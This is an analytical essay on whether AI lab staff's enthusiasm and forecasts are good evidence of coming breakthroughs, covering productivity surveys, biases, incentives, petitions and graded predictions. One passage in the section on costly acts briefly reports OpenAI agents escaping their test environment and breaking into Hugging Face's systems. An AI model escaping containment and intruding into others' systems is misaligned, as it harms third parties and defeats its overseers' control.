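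Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June, reported a March poll of 130 people across the company's research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. That last condition removes some of the problem of counting optional work, such as websites, that people wouldn't have done without AI. But Anthropic also wrote that the true gain was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the question, and it cited METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

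These are the main figures from surveys so far:

| Published | Respondents | Typical self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | 1.5 times as productive |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic technical staff, on Opus 4.6 | 2 times as productive |
| April to June 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff, on Mythos Preview | 4 times the output |
| May 2026 | 349 technical workers, surveyed by METR | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |

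Anthropic changed both the respondents and the question between surveys, so the rise from 1.5 to 4 does not by itself show dramatic acceleration. The 16 respondents in the Opus 4.6 survey also disagreed widely, reporting gains from 30% to 700%.

Kwa tried to estimate AI's effect on researchers' output without surveying them. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If AI-written code is nearly twice as long as human code for the same task, the factor is closer to two. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, but others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

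In the spring of 2026, staff said AI made them work four times as fast, an outsider using their code output estimated about 2.5 times, and a sceptical outsider guessed 1.55. Most likely AI was helping a great deal and staff were overstating how much. Still, by August, Anthropic's private central estimate was that AI had sped up its research by just under a factor of two. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling research output requires employees to work about 3.5 times as fast. If the private estimate was right, the staff's fourfold answers were probably premature but not absurd.

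During the first weeks of internal use, several people at Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The company looked into each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it. An outsider who hears about the mood in a lab during those first weeks is therefore likely to hear an exaggerated account of a real improvement.

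### Which way the pressure runs

Lowering the estimates in the Opus 4.6 survey to correct for enthusiasm would have been a mistake, because staff had reasons to answer low. They knew that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and a high answer could have created work and obligations for their employer. Staff who knew how the company had handled the survey also had reason to expect a follow-up message if they gave a high answer. The pressure to answer low may have been mild, since Anthropic had already promised to write the main safety report that crossing the threshold would have required.

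Answers to productivity surveys are more likely to be too high. A large gain makes the company's product look good and may make the employee look good. People can also mistake enjoyment for speed. Kwa suspects that some researchers write more code than they need to because coding with AI is fun. With Mythos Preview, most staff said the model could not replace an entry-level colleague, while a larger group reported that it had multiplied their output by four. Both answers could be true, because a tool can help someone a great deal without being able to do their job, but both also suited the company.

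Employees' motives also differ. Someone who thinks Anthropic is moving too fast might give a high answer to the threshold question in the hope of more precautions. Outsiders can rarely know who did this, but it helps to consider what a person stood to lose by giving a high answer. By that standard, the five initial "yes" answers about Opus 4.6 deserved more attention than the final result suggested, and the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview deserved less.

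The company's checks can also bias the result in one direction. After the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic questioned only the people who had rated the model highly. With Mythos Preview, it investigated claims of major contributions and acknowledged that this focus on positive claims made its findings less representative. Checking impressive claims is sensible because they matter most if true, but nobody seems to have looked for contributions that staff had missed, so the checks could only make the model look weaker.

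### Surveys that could work as an early signal

Most of these surveys were published with the model they covered, or later. The Opus 4.6 results were in the model's system card, by which time customers could try the model themselves. The Mythos Preview poll was more useful because the public couldn't use the model. Greenblatt called the poll roughly the only direct public evidence of how much the model was accelerating research. A survey could be a leading indicator only if it covered models that were still internal and the company published it quickly.

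People who study these surveys disagree about whom to ask. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers to estimate the gains of the staff around them, because they may be less biased than the people doing the work. Redwood Research's Greenblatt would rather ask employees who have thought hard about what the question means, even if they aren't typical of the company. Ideally, he would have a third party run the survey the same way at several companies. A reader of his post proposed that outsiders only write the questions and let the labs ask them.

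METR would like to repeat its survey inside major AI companies and to survey the same people over time, so that it can compare their predictions with their later reports. In its first survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable in March 2026 and expected that to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027.

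## Why enthusiasm can run high without a breakthrough

Anthropic's staff probably overstated how much Mythos Preview helped them, even though the model was a real advance. People at AI companies can also be enthusiastic for reasons that have little to do with any model, such as who takes these jobs and how the companies pay their staff. For predicting a breakthrough, the size of these effects matters less than whether they change from month to month.

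### Who joins, who leaves and who posts

People are probably more likely to work on AI if they expect it to advance quickly than if they expect it to stall. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, argues that AI experts therefore tend to be more optimistic than random people with the same knowledge would be. The group compared past predictions and found that people working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did.

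Enthusiasts may also be more willing to answer surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked several groups when there would be an even chance of machines doing most human jobs as well as a typical person. The response rate was 65% among attendees of two AGI conferences, whose median answer was 2040, but only 29% among the 100 most-cited AI researchers, whose median was 2050. Enthusiasm may not fully explain the difference in response rates, because the attendees knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted the conferences. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) warned that their survey about conscious computers probably overrepresented people who considered the subject important.

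Some evidence suggests that selection happens at the frontier labs too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in the late summer of 2025. Some lab researchers said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. Current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. The four former lab researchers had mixed views, as we might expect if doubters tend to leave. But four is a very small sample, and they may have changed their minds after leaving.

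When doubters leave a team, its average enthusiasm rises even though nobody has become more optimistic. Suppose five members of a team rate progress at eight out of ten and the other five rate it at four, for an average of six. If three of the doubters resign, the average rises to almost seven.

Outsiders also hear mostly from the people with the strongest feelings. By July 28, 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition by AI company employees that Curi wrote about in October. Only 70 of them had left a public comment, according to a copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). If one employee in 200 at a company of 4,000 is euphoric in an ordinary week, those 20 people are enough to fill an outsider's Twitter feed.

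The best reply is that optimists may be optimistic because they know more. AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the differences it found. One former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember that the arguments sceptics made two and four years earlier "just turned out to be false". Academics aren't a neutral comparison group either. One PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of explosive AI progress risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

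A recent result also favours the optimists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. An unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the problems in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). One result can't show that the optimists were well calibrated, but it is a reason not to make the correction of decades that AI Impacts' estimate of the bias would suggest.

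### Shares and fundraising

Staff at AI companies own a lot of stock. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). By June 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares (HR Reporter, *AI liquidity*). When Anthropic went public in November, Palazzolo expected many of its employees to become millionaires, if not billionaires (*Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). These employees gain when investors expect AI to advance quickly.

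But an ordinary engineer earns almost nothing by exaggerating. For someone with $1.5 million in OpenAI stock to make $15,000 from a post, the post would have to raise the company's value by 1%, or more than $8 billion at the $830 billion valuation that Fortune mentions. Most employees are therefore more likely to be enthusiastic because they find it easy to believe good news about something they own than because they are deliberately promoting the company.

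Executives have a much stronger motive to sound enthusiastic, because investors and recruits listen to them. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the labs need to raise "another $20 billion every year", and that the key is to show growing revenue and manage investors' expectations. Good researchers can also choose where to work, and many want to join the lab that seems closest to succeeding.

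Incentives explain constant enthusiasm better than they explain a sudden increase. Employees own shares in dull months too, so their shares probably don't explain a week of unusual excitement unless a funding round or stock market listing is near.

### Cheap talk and costly acts

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it requires no sacrifice and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when two friends arrange where to meet. It is much less informative when the speaker wants to be believed whether or not the statement is true. A lab employee can post "I'm stunned" as easily when exaggerating as when sincere.

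A sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity if someone who doesn't believe the message would be less willing to make it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good example. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have owned any of his equity, and that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He would have received his first shares around early November, shortly before the company went public. He would have had strong reason to wait if he had wanted to promote Anthropic or had not believed his own warning, so he was almost certainly sincere.

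Outsiders still can't tell from his sincerity whether a breakthrough was coming, because he was warning about where the race between the labs would lead. He also got attention in return for the money. Forlini (2026) reports that his post had more than 150 million views within two days. Most departures are even harder to interpret. *The Lab Vibepocalypse* speculates about why so many people were leaving, but concedes that happy people leave great companies.

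Selling shares can also be costly, because an employee who expects a breakthrough should want to keep them. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* reported that the company planned to let some staff sell. Anyone who sold at that price missed a large gain, because Anthropic was worth several times as much by the time it went public. A seller may have doubted that progress would continue, but may just as easily have wanted to buy a house or avoid keeping all their savings in one company.

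A company may also slow its own work without having made a breakthrough. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in August, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, Axios reported. A pause can put a company behind its competitors, so OpenAI's leaders were probably worried. But they were reacting to a failure of control, and would have had reason to pause even if the agents were no more capable than outsiders expected.

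Signing *Pacing the Frontier* required less sacrifice than any of this. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so his employees were hardly defying him by signing. Still, nearly a quarter of the signers on akrolsmir's list were anonymous, which suggests that some expected trouble.

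Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that tech companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company's warning that AI is becoming dangerous is more credible if the company then accepts a law that costs it money.

### A hundred people and one demonstration

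Colleagues watch the same demonstrations, read the same internal messages and talk to each other at lunch, so the enthusiasm of a whole group may give an outsider no more evidence than a single observation. If a hundred engineers separately try a new model on a hundred different tasks, some will be lucky and others unlucky, and their mistakes will largely cancel out. But if all hundred watch one demonstration that went unusually well, they will all be too impressed, and they may then excite colleagues who haven't seen the model.

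There is little direct evidence of how much moods spread among colleagues inside AI companies. Participants told Field and colleagues that people who work for the same kind of employer tend to think alike, and lab staff said their leaders encouraged discussion of AI that improves itself. Moods could be spreading through these discussions, but colleagues might also agree because the lab hired similar people or because they have all seen the same good evidence.

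*Pacing the Frontier* shows why counting signers can be misleading. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and it is easier for a junior employee to sign something once the boss has. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that he had signed partly because the statement would help to create "common knowledge", meaning that people would know that others also saw a possible need to coordinate, and would know that the others knew it too. This helps people coordinate, but it also means that some may have signed because others had.

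Still, one observation can be very good evidence. A computer-checked proof that excites a hundred mathematicians is much stronger evidence than a hundred separate impressions of a chatbot. An outsider who hears that a whole team is amazed should therefore try to find out what the team saw before giving weight to the number of people who are amazed.

### Closeness to the work

Engineers see a new model mostly through their own work, and may mistake a large gain there for a general one. In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Clark describes a summer 2026 experiment that shows how different a model can look from two positions. The experiment tested an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

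The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the agent to answer them through its own research. The agent solved the engineering problems, but it settled on a few approaches too early and had trouble abandoning the bad ones. The papers' authors graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, complaining that they were impenetrable and contained no novel contribution. An engineer who had watched only the coding might have concluded that the agent was ready to do research.

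In the same issue of the newsletter, Clark reported that OpenAI had used an internal version of Astra to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Clark thought this suggested more than engineering ability. An employee's mood that summer could therefore depend heavily on whether they worked with the mathematicians or had just asked an agent for a new research idea.

Specialists are sometimes right to generalise, though, because improvements in AI often spread to other tasks. In August 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could make a four-legged robot carry out a series of tasks, and on its own the model failed completely. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of them in under ten minutes. According to Clark, Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve its models at robotics and attributed the gain to general scaling. A programmer who was amazed by the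 newer model's code and guessed that it had also improved at other tasks would have been right in the case of robotics.

### What makes the news

A collection of honest statements can be biased if people speak up only when they have something dramatic to say. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. The writers who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others don't. A reader who collects the predictions finds only early ones, even though half of the writers may expect it later.

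News about lab mood has the same problem, because ordinary weeks don't make the news, and readers then mostly share the most alarming stories.

How far a story spreads is also a poor guide to how much the mood has changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people had long been making versions of Coxon's argument. Coxon's post may have spread so widely partly because of the other news. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra five days earlier, and it announced the proof of the Millennium Prize problem on the day he resigned. More than 1,100 people had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks before, so the alarm was not new in September, though it might have seemed so to someone who first noticed it then.

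But publicity can also make insiders sound calmer than they are. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear privately. If he is right, outsiders hear too much from the most excitable junior staff and too little of what senior people really think.

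### When rivals agree

*Pacing the Frontier* has signers who worked at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies. They have access to different unreleased models and no obvious reason to promote each other's products. When they all say that progress is unusually fast, a single misleading demonstration can't explain it.

Most researchers at rival labs probably own stock in some AI company, many have worked at more than one, and they all see the same public results. Their judgements therefore aren't fully independent, though agreement among rivals is still better evidence than agreement among colleagues.

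Two of the comments from Google also count against the theory that insiders are too optimistic. Matthew Rahtz wrote that the recent pace had been "a shock" even after three years of testing what AI models can do. Stephanie Chan wrote that progress had surprised her every few months, even though she kept updating her predictions. If labs mainly attracted people with inflated expectations, those people should usually be disappointed, but Chan had repeatedly expected too little. Both chose to sign a statement about rapid progress, so they may not be typical of Google's staff.

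### Changes and levels

Even a badly biased group can be a useful source if its bias stays the same. Suppose a lab's staff rate AI progress each month from zero to ten, and their ratings are always two points higher than the evidence justifies.

| Month | Rating the evidence justifies | Rating the staff give |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 6 |
| February | 4 | 6 |
| March | 4 | 6 |
| April | 7 | 9 |

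An outsider who hears only April's rating of nine will be too impressed. One who has also heard the earlier ratings can see that the mood rose by three points, which is how much the evidence improved. The outsider doesn't need to know the size of the bias, because it cancels: (7 + 2) − (4 + 2) = 3.

This works only while the bias is constant. If the company is about to sell shares and its staff become five points too cheerful, they will give a nine in April even though the evidence still justifies only a four. Outsiders can't detect this from the ratings alone, so they have to ask what else changed that month. Even a constant bias can hide progress near the top of the scale. If the evidence improves from an eight to a ten, staff with a two-point bias will say ten both times, so outsiders can't use their ratings to spot an exceptional release.

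Selection and share ownership usually change slowly, so comparing enthusiasm from one month to the next removes most of their effect. It removes much less of the effect of enthusiasm spreading between colleagues, which can turn a small improvement into a large change of mood across a company. People can also overrate the new demonstrations that come with each model, and journalists pay more attention once the mood is already strong.

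It is therefore safest to compare statements by the same people, in the same setting, at times when they had similar reasons to sound excited. Gwern's comparison of Altman's statements from November 2024 and January 2025 meets most of these conditions. But OpenAI demonstrated o3 between those dates, so outsiders already knew of one good reason for Altman to sound more confident.

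## How insiders' dated forecasts have turned out

Outsiders can check a dated forecast once its date has passed, which they can't do with excitement alone. People who build AI have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and the most famous early ones were badly wrong.

### The founders

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, also lists Simon's 1965 forecast that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast of a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

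These men had used the best programs of their day before almost anyone else, but they learned little from them about the following decades. Other people in the field were much less confident, so the founders' forecasts were a poor guide to what people close to the work believed. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how long it would take to reach adult human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom reproduce the results. Nobody chose five years, 1% chose ten and 17% chose 20. The largest group, 25%, expected it to take more than 50.

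By 2006, the experts were more cautious still. At a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. A hundred of them said it would take more than 50 years or never happen.

### Todd's comparison

In 2025 and 2026, most forecasters who missed were too cautious. Todd compared superforecasters, the general public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of results. He also included *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. These are some of the forecasts that he checked:

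| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
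| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept selling at its current rate.

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most forecasters. He expected AI to score 97% in 2030, and it nearly got there more than three years early. He blames two mistakes for his underestimate. He put his numbers between two trends, and he expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points. If scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees the first rise and expects the next model to add another two points will fall further behind with every release. Todd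 had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

Not every forecast was too low. Todd expected the leading companies to have $225 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, which may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Company leaders mostly forecast in essays, interviews and posts, so their record is harder to put in a table. By Todd's rule, what they expected in six months took six to 18 months, so they were only a little too optimistic. If the waits were spread evenly over that range, the average was a year, twice what the leaders had forecast.

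It is less clear how to apply the rule to longer forecasts. In January 2025, Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". If delays grow in proportion to the forecast, the systems he expected within three years could take nine, or until early 2034. If leaders are never more than a year late, the systems should arrive by the end of 2028. No three-year forecast from Todd's 18 months has come due, so we can't tell from that period which is right.

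### What AI researchers expected in mathematics

Researchers' largest known forecasting error is in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, less than two years after the survey.

The survey chose people who had published at top AI conferences, so its median combines the forecasts of lab staff, academics and other researchers. It is evidence about AI researchers in general, and an outsider shouldn't use it as evidence for or against insiders' forecasts.

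Researchers probably weren't very confident in their distant forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier between two surveys taken a year apart, moving to 2047. In the later survey, the median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the technology, was 2116. Even when the definition stays the same, the question's framing can shift the answer by ten to 15 years.

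Some people who followed AI closely did no better at forecasting its progress in mathematics. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He hadn't expected models to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt no longer worked at Google, so he wasn't an insider in the sense used here.

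### Lab staff on a forecasting panel

A better way to compare insiders with others is to ask everyone the same questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has done this every month since June 2025 with 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say that debates about AI revolve around bold claims but rarely produce precise, falsifiable forecasts. Their co-authors include Philip Tetlock, who is known for his research on superforecasters, and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against deferring to insiders.

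In the panel's first results, people in the industry do not seem unusually optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) compares computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts with each other on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The groups made largely similar forecasts, although individuals within them disagreed widely.

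This is weak evidence about insiders, though, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. If those 20 put the chance of some event 20 percentage points higher than the other 56 did, the industry group's average would rise by only about five points, which could easily go unnoticed in a comparison between groups. Lab staff who volunteer for a monthly forecasting panel may also be more careful than their colleagues. The institute could settle much of this by scoring the 20 separately.

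The panel differed clearly from the heads of AI companies. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert expected US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with the 6.8% implied by the existing trend. On mathematics, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That forecast was far more optimistic than the December 2024 survey, but it was still too slow.

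Even the panel's numbers are easy to misread. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. It corrected the wording after a reader pointed out that panel members had instead predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario was the closest match to reality. A predicted share is not a probability, since a forecaster can expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election.

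The panel had become somewhat more optimistic by its eighth round, in April and May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon of any model to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, already close to the year-end forecast with more than seven months left.

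The median expert also thought AI would not have an even chance of reaching eight hours on this measure until 2030. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings. Even if time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, METR's older and slower estimate, that would take less than ten months. Superforecasters, who had been the more cautious group when the panel began, answered 2028.

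Superforecasters have not always done worse than specialists. In an earlier tournament, held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, 169 participants forecast AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. General forecasting skill may have been enough because most of those subjects had no sudden change of trend like the one in AI.

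### Bold claims that missed

Todd's verdict on company leaders looks generous next to some of their best-known claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by August 2026, and only one had come true:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI makes radiologists obsolete by about 2021 | Missed |
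| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Came true |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |

Amodei, Musk and Altman all ran companies that train frontier models, and all three made forecasts that were wrong. Yudkowsky, who has spent years warning about AI and has never worked at such a company, made the correct forecast.

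Musk's forecast for 2025 is the clearest miss. In December 2024 he wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. He added that the probability of AI surpassing all humans combined by 2030 was about 100%. If that second forecast fails, it will count heavily against his calibration because he was almost certain of it.

Other verdicts depend more on how one reads the claim. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger graded him on the number of radiologists in the US, which rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether AI had become better at reading scans, because a hospital could have excellent software and still need more radiologists.

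Altman's prediction about agents is also open to interpretation. General-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025, but coding agents did not, and Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $500 million by September. A software company might reasonably have said that agents had joined its workforce, while most other employers would have said they hadn't. Whether Amodei's forecast came true depends largely on whose code one counts, because programmers at AI companies adopted these tools much earlier than most.

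Leaders' more ambitious forecasts are mostly still open:

| Leader | Date of statement | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | End of 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI during Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something one could reasonably call AGI | 2030 to 2035, perhaps the early end |

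If we include Musk's missed date, leaders' expectations for something like human-level AI range from 2025 to 2035. Each could see his own company's unreleased models. Their definitions of human-level AI differ, which explains some of the range. But the RAND review found that people at the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how soon AGI will arrive, so access to a lab's results evidently leaves a lot of room for judgement.

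### How the choice of questions changes the score

Todd thinks that leaders did well, while the Ledger records three misses out of three. Both can be right because they measure different things. Suppose a leader predicts ten advances within six months, and all ten arrive after a year. The Ledger would record ten misses, while Todd would count ten short delays and rank the leader above a researcher who had expected the same advances in 2040.

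Grading by deadline is also much harder on optimists than on pessimists. If a researcher predicts that AI will solve a famous problem by 2054 and it does so in 2026, a grader who checks only whether the deadline was met will mark the forecast correct. All five of the Ledger's settled forecasts were predictions that something would happen by a certain date. The Ledger also lists Yann LeCun's more pessimistic forecast that human-level AI was a decade away, but it is not yet due.

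AI Forecast Ledger's list is also very short, so a few results can change its score a lot. In its early September issue, the score was still one out of five, but three of the six open forecasts were on track, up from one in August. If all three come true and nothing else changes, the score will rise from 20% to 50%. A site that selects the most prominent predictions will also tend to select the most extreme ones, because a leader who says that next year's model will be somewhat better gets little attention.

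Scores can depend on the grading method even when forecasters grade their own work carefully, as happened with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their numerical predictions had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, an advance predicted to take a year would take about 18 months. They calculated this figure after grouping related predictions into categories. When they counted each prediction separately, the average was 75% and the median 84%, though they consider this a worse measure. In July, with more data, they raised their main estimate to about 75%.

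The results also varied by subject. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but the best model reached 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and it reached about $20 billion. A critic could therefore cite the software test to call the scenario hype, or the revenue to call it too cautious.

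For time horizons, the score depended on the version of the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model from April 2025, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published with the scenario, which contained an error.

### Private knowledge or optimism?

Company leaders' forecasts have still been less far off than most groups' since early 2025. The leaders may have known things that outsiders didn't, or they may just have been optimists during a period when AI moved fast. Simon and Newell were optimists too, and the chess championship took almost four times as long as they had predicted. That isn't far outside Todd's range for today's leaders, whose predictions took up to three times as long. The main difference is that Simon and Newell were looking ten years ahead, so they were off by about three decades, while a threefold delay on a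 six-month forecast adds only a year.

If private knowledge were the main reason, leaders should have done best on forecasts for the next few months, which is about as far ahead as their information reaches. But the forecasts that Amodei, Musk and Altman got wrong all covered about a year or less. These are only three forecasts, and people remember them because they failed, but one would not expect such misses from people who see results early.

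Many outsiders also forecast well with public information alone. The survey that Epoch AI analysed had 421 respondents, recruited mainly through Twitter and a newsletter. Most said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. At the start of 2025, their median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was almost exactly right. It was also higher than the 32% that Todd predicted a few months later for the end of 2026. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which a human expert scores 1, the respondents expected AI to reach 1.1, and it reached 1.13.

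Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people with the best records on AI earned them by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to work as agents. His forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. He had no access to a frontier lab's results, and he did best where he could follow a public trend.

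Half of the respondents in Epoch AI's survey expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts for 2025 were higher than the others' but no more accurate. The respondents with later dates did slightly better, although the difference was not statistically significant. So even in a fast year, being more optimistic than the trend did not make forecasts more accurate. As a group, the respondents were probably far more optimistic than the general public, but they still tended to underestimate revenue. Their median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual total was $30.4 billion.

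The best case for private knowledge comes from November 2026. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They had not expected this. Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, had given a 50% chance that before 2029 a company forced to choose would keep its AI researchers over its human ones. After METR's report, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027.

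These forecasters were among the most optimistic outsiders and follow public trends closely, yet evidence from inside one company made them bring their forecasts forward by a year or more. Anthropic had reached a similar private estimate of its speed by August, so its staff could have made the same change about three months earlier. Nobody can yet say whether the new forecasts are better, because that depends on what happens in 2027.

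Private knowledge and optimism are also hard to separate, since insiders may be optimistic partly because of what they have seen. In early 2025, for example, lab staff had better evidence than outsiders that the faster trend would last. That probably explains part of the leaders' advantage, but outsiders who assumed the trend would continue got most of the same benefit.

LEAP could test this by comparing its 20 members from the leading companies with equally optimistic members who work elsewhere. If the lab staff did better on questions about the next three months but no better on questions about 2030, private knowledge would be the likely reason. If the two groups did equally well over every time span, the lab staff's advantage over other forecasters would have come from optimism. A year in which AI progress slowed would be an even better test, since uninformed optimists would badly overestimate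 progress, while people who had seen the slowdown inside a lab could lower their forecasts in time.

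## What insider mood has predicted in other fields

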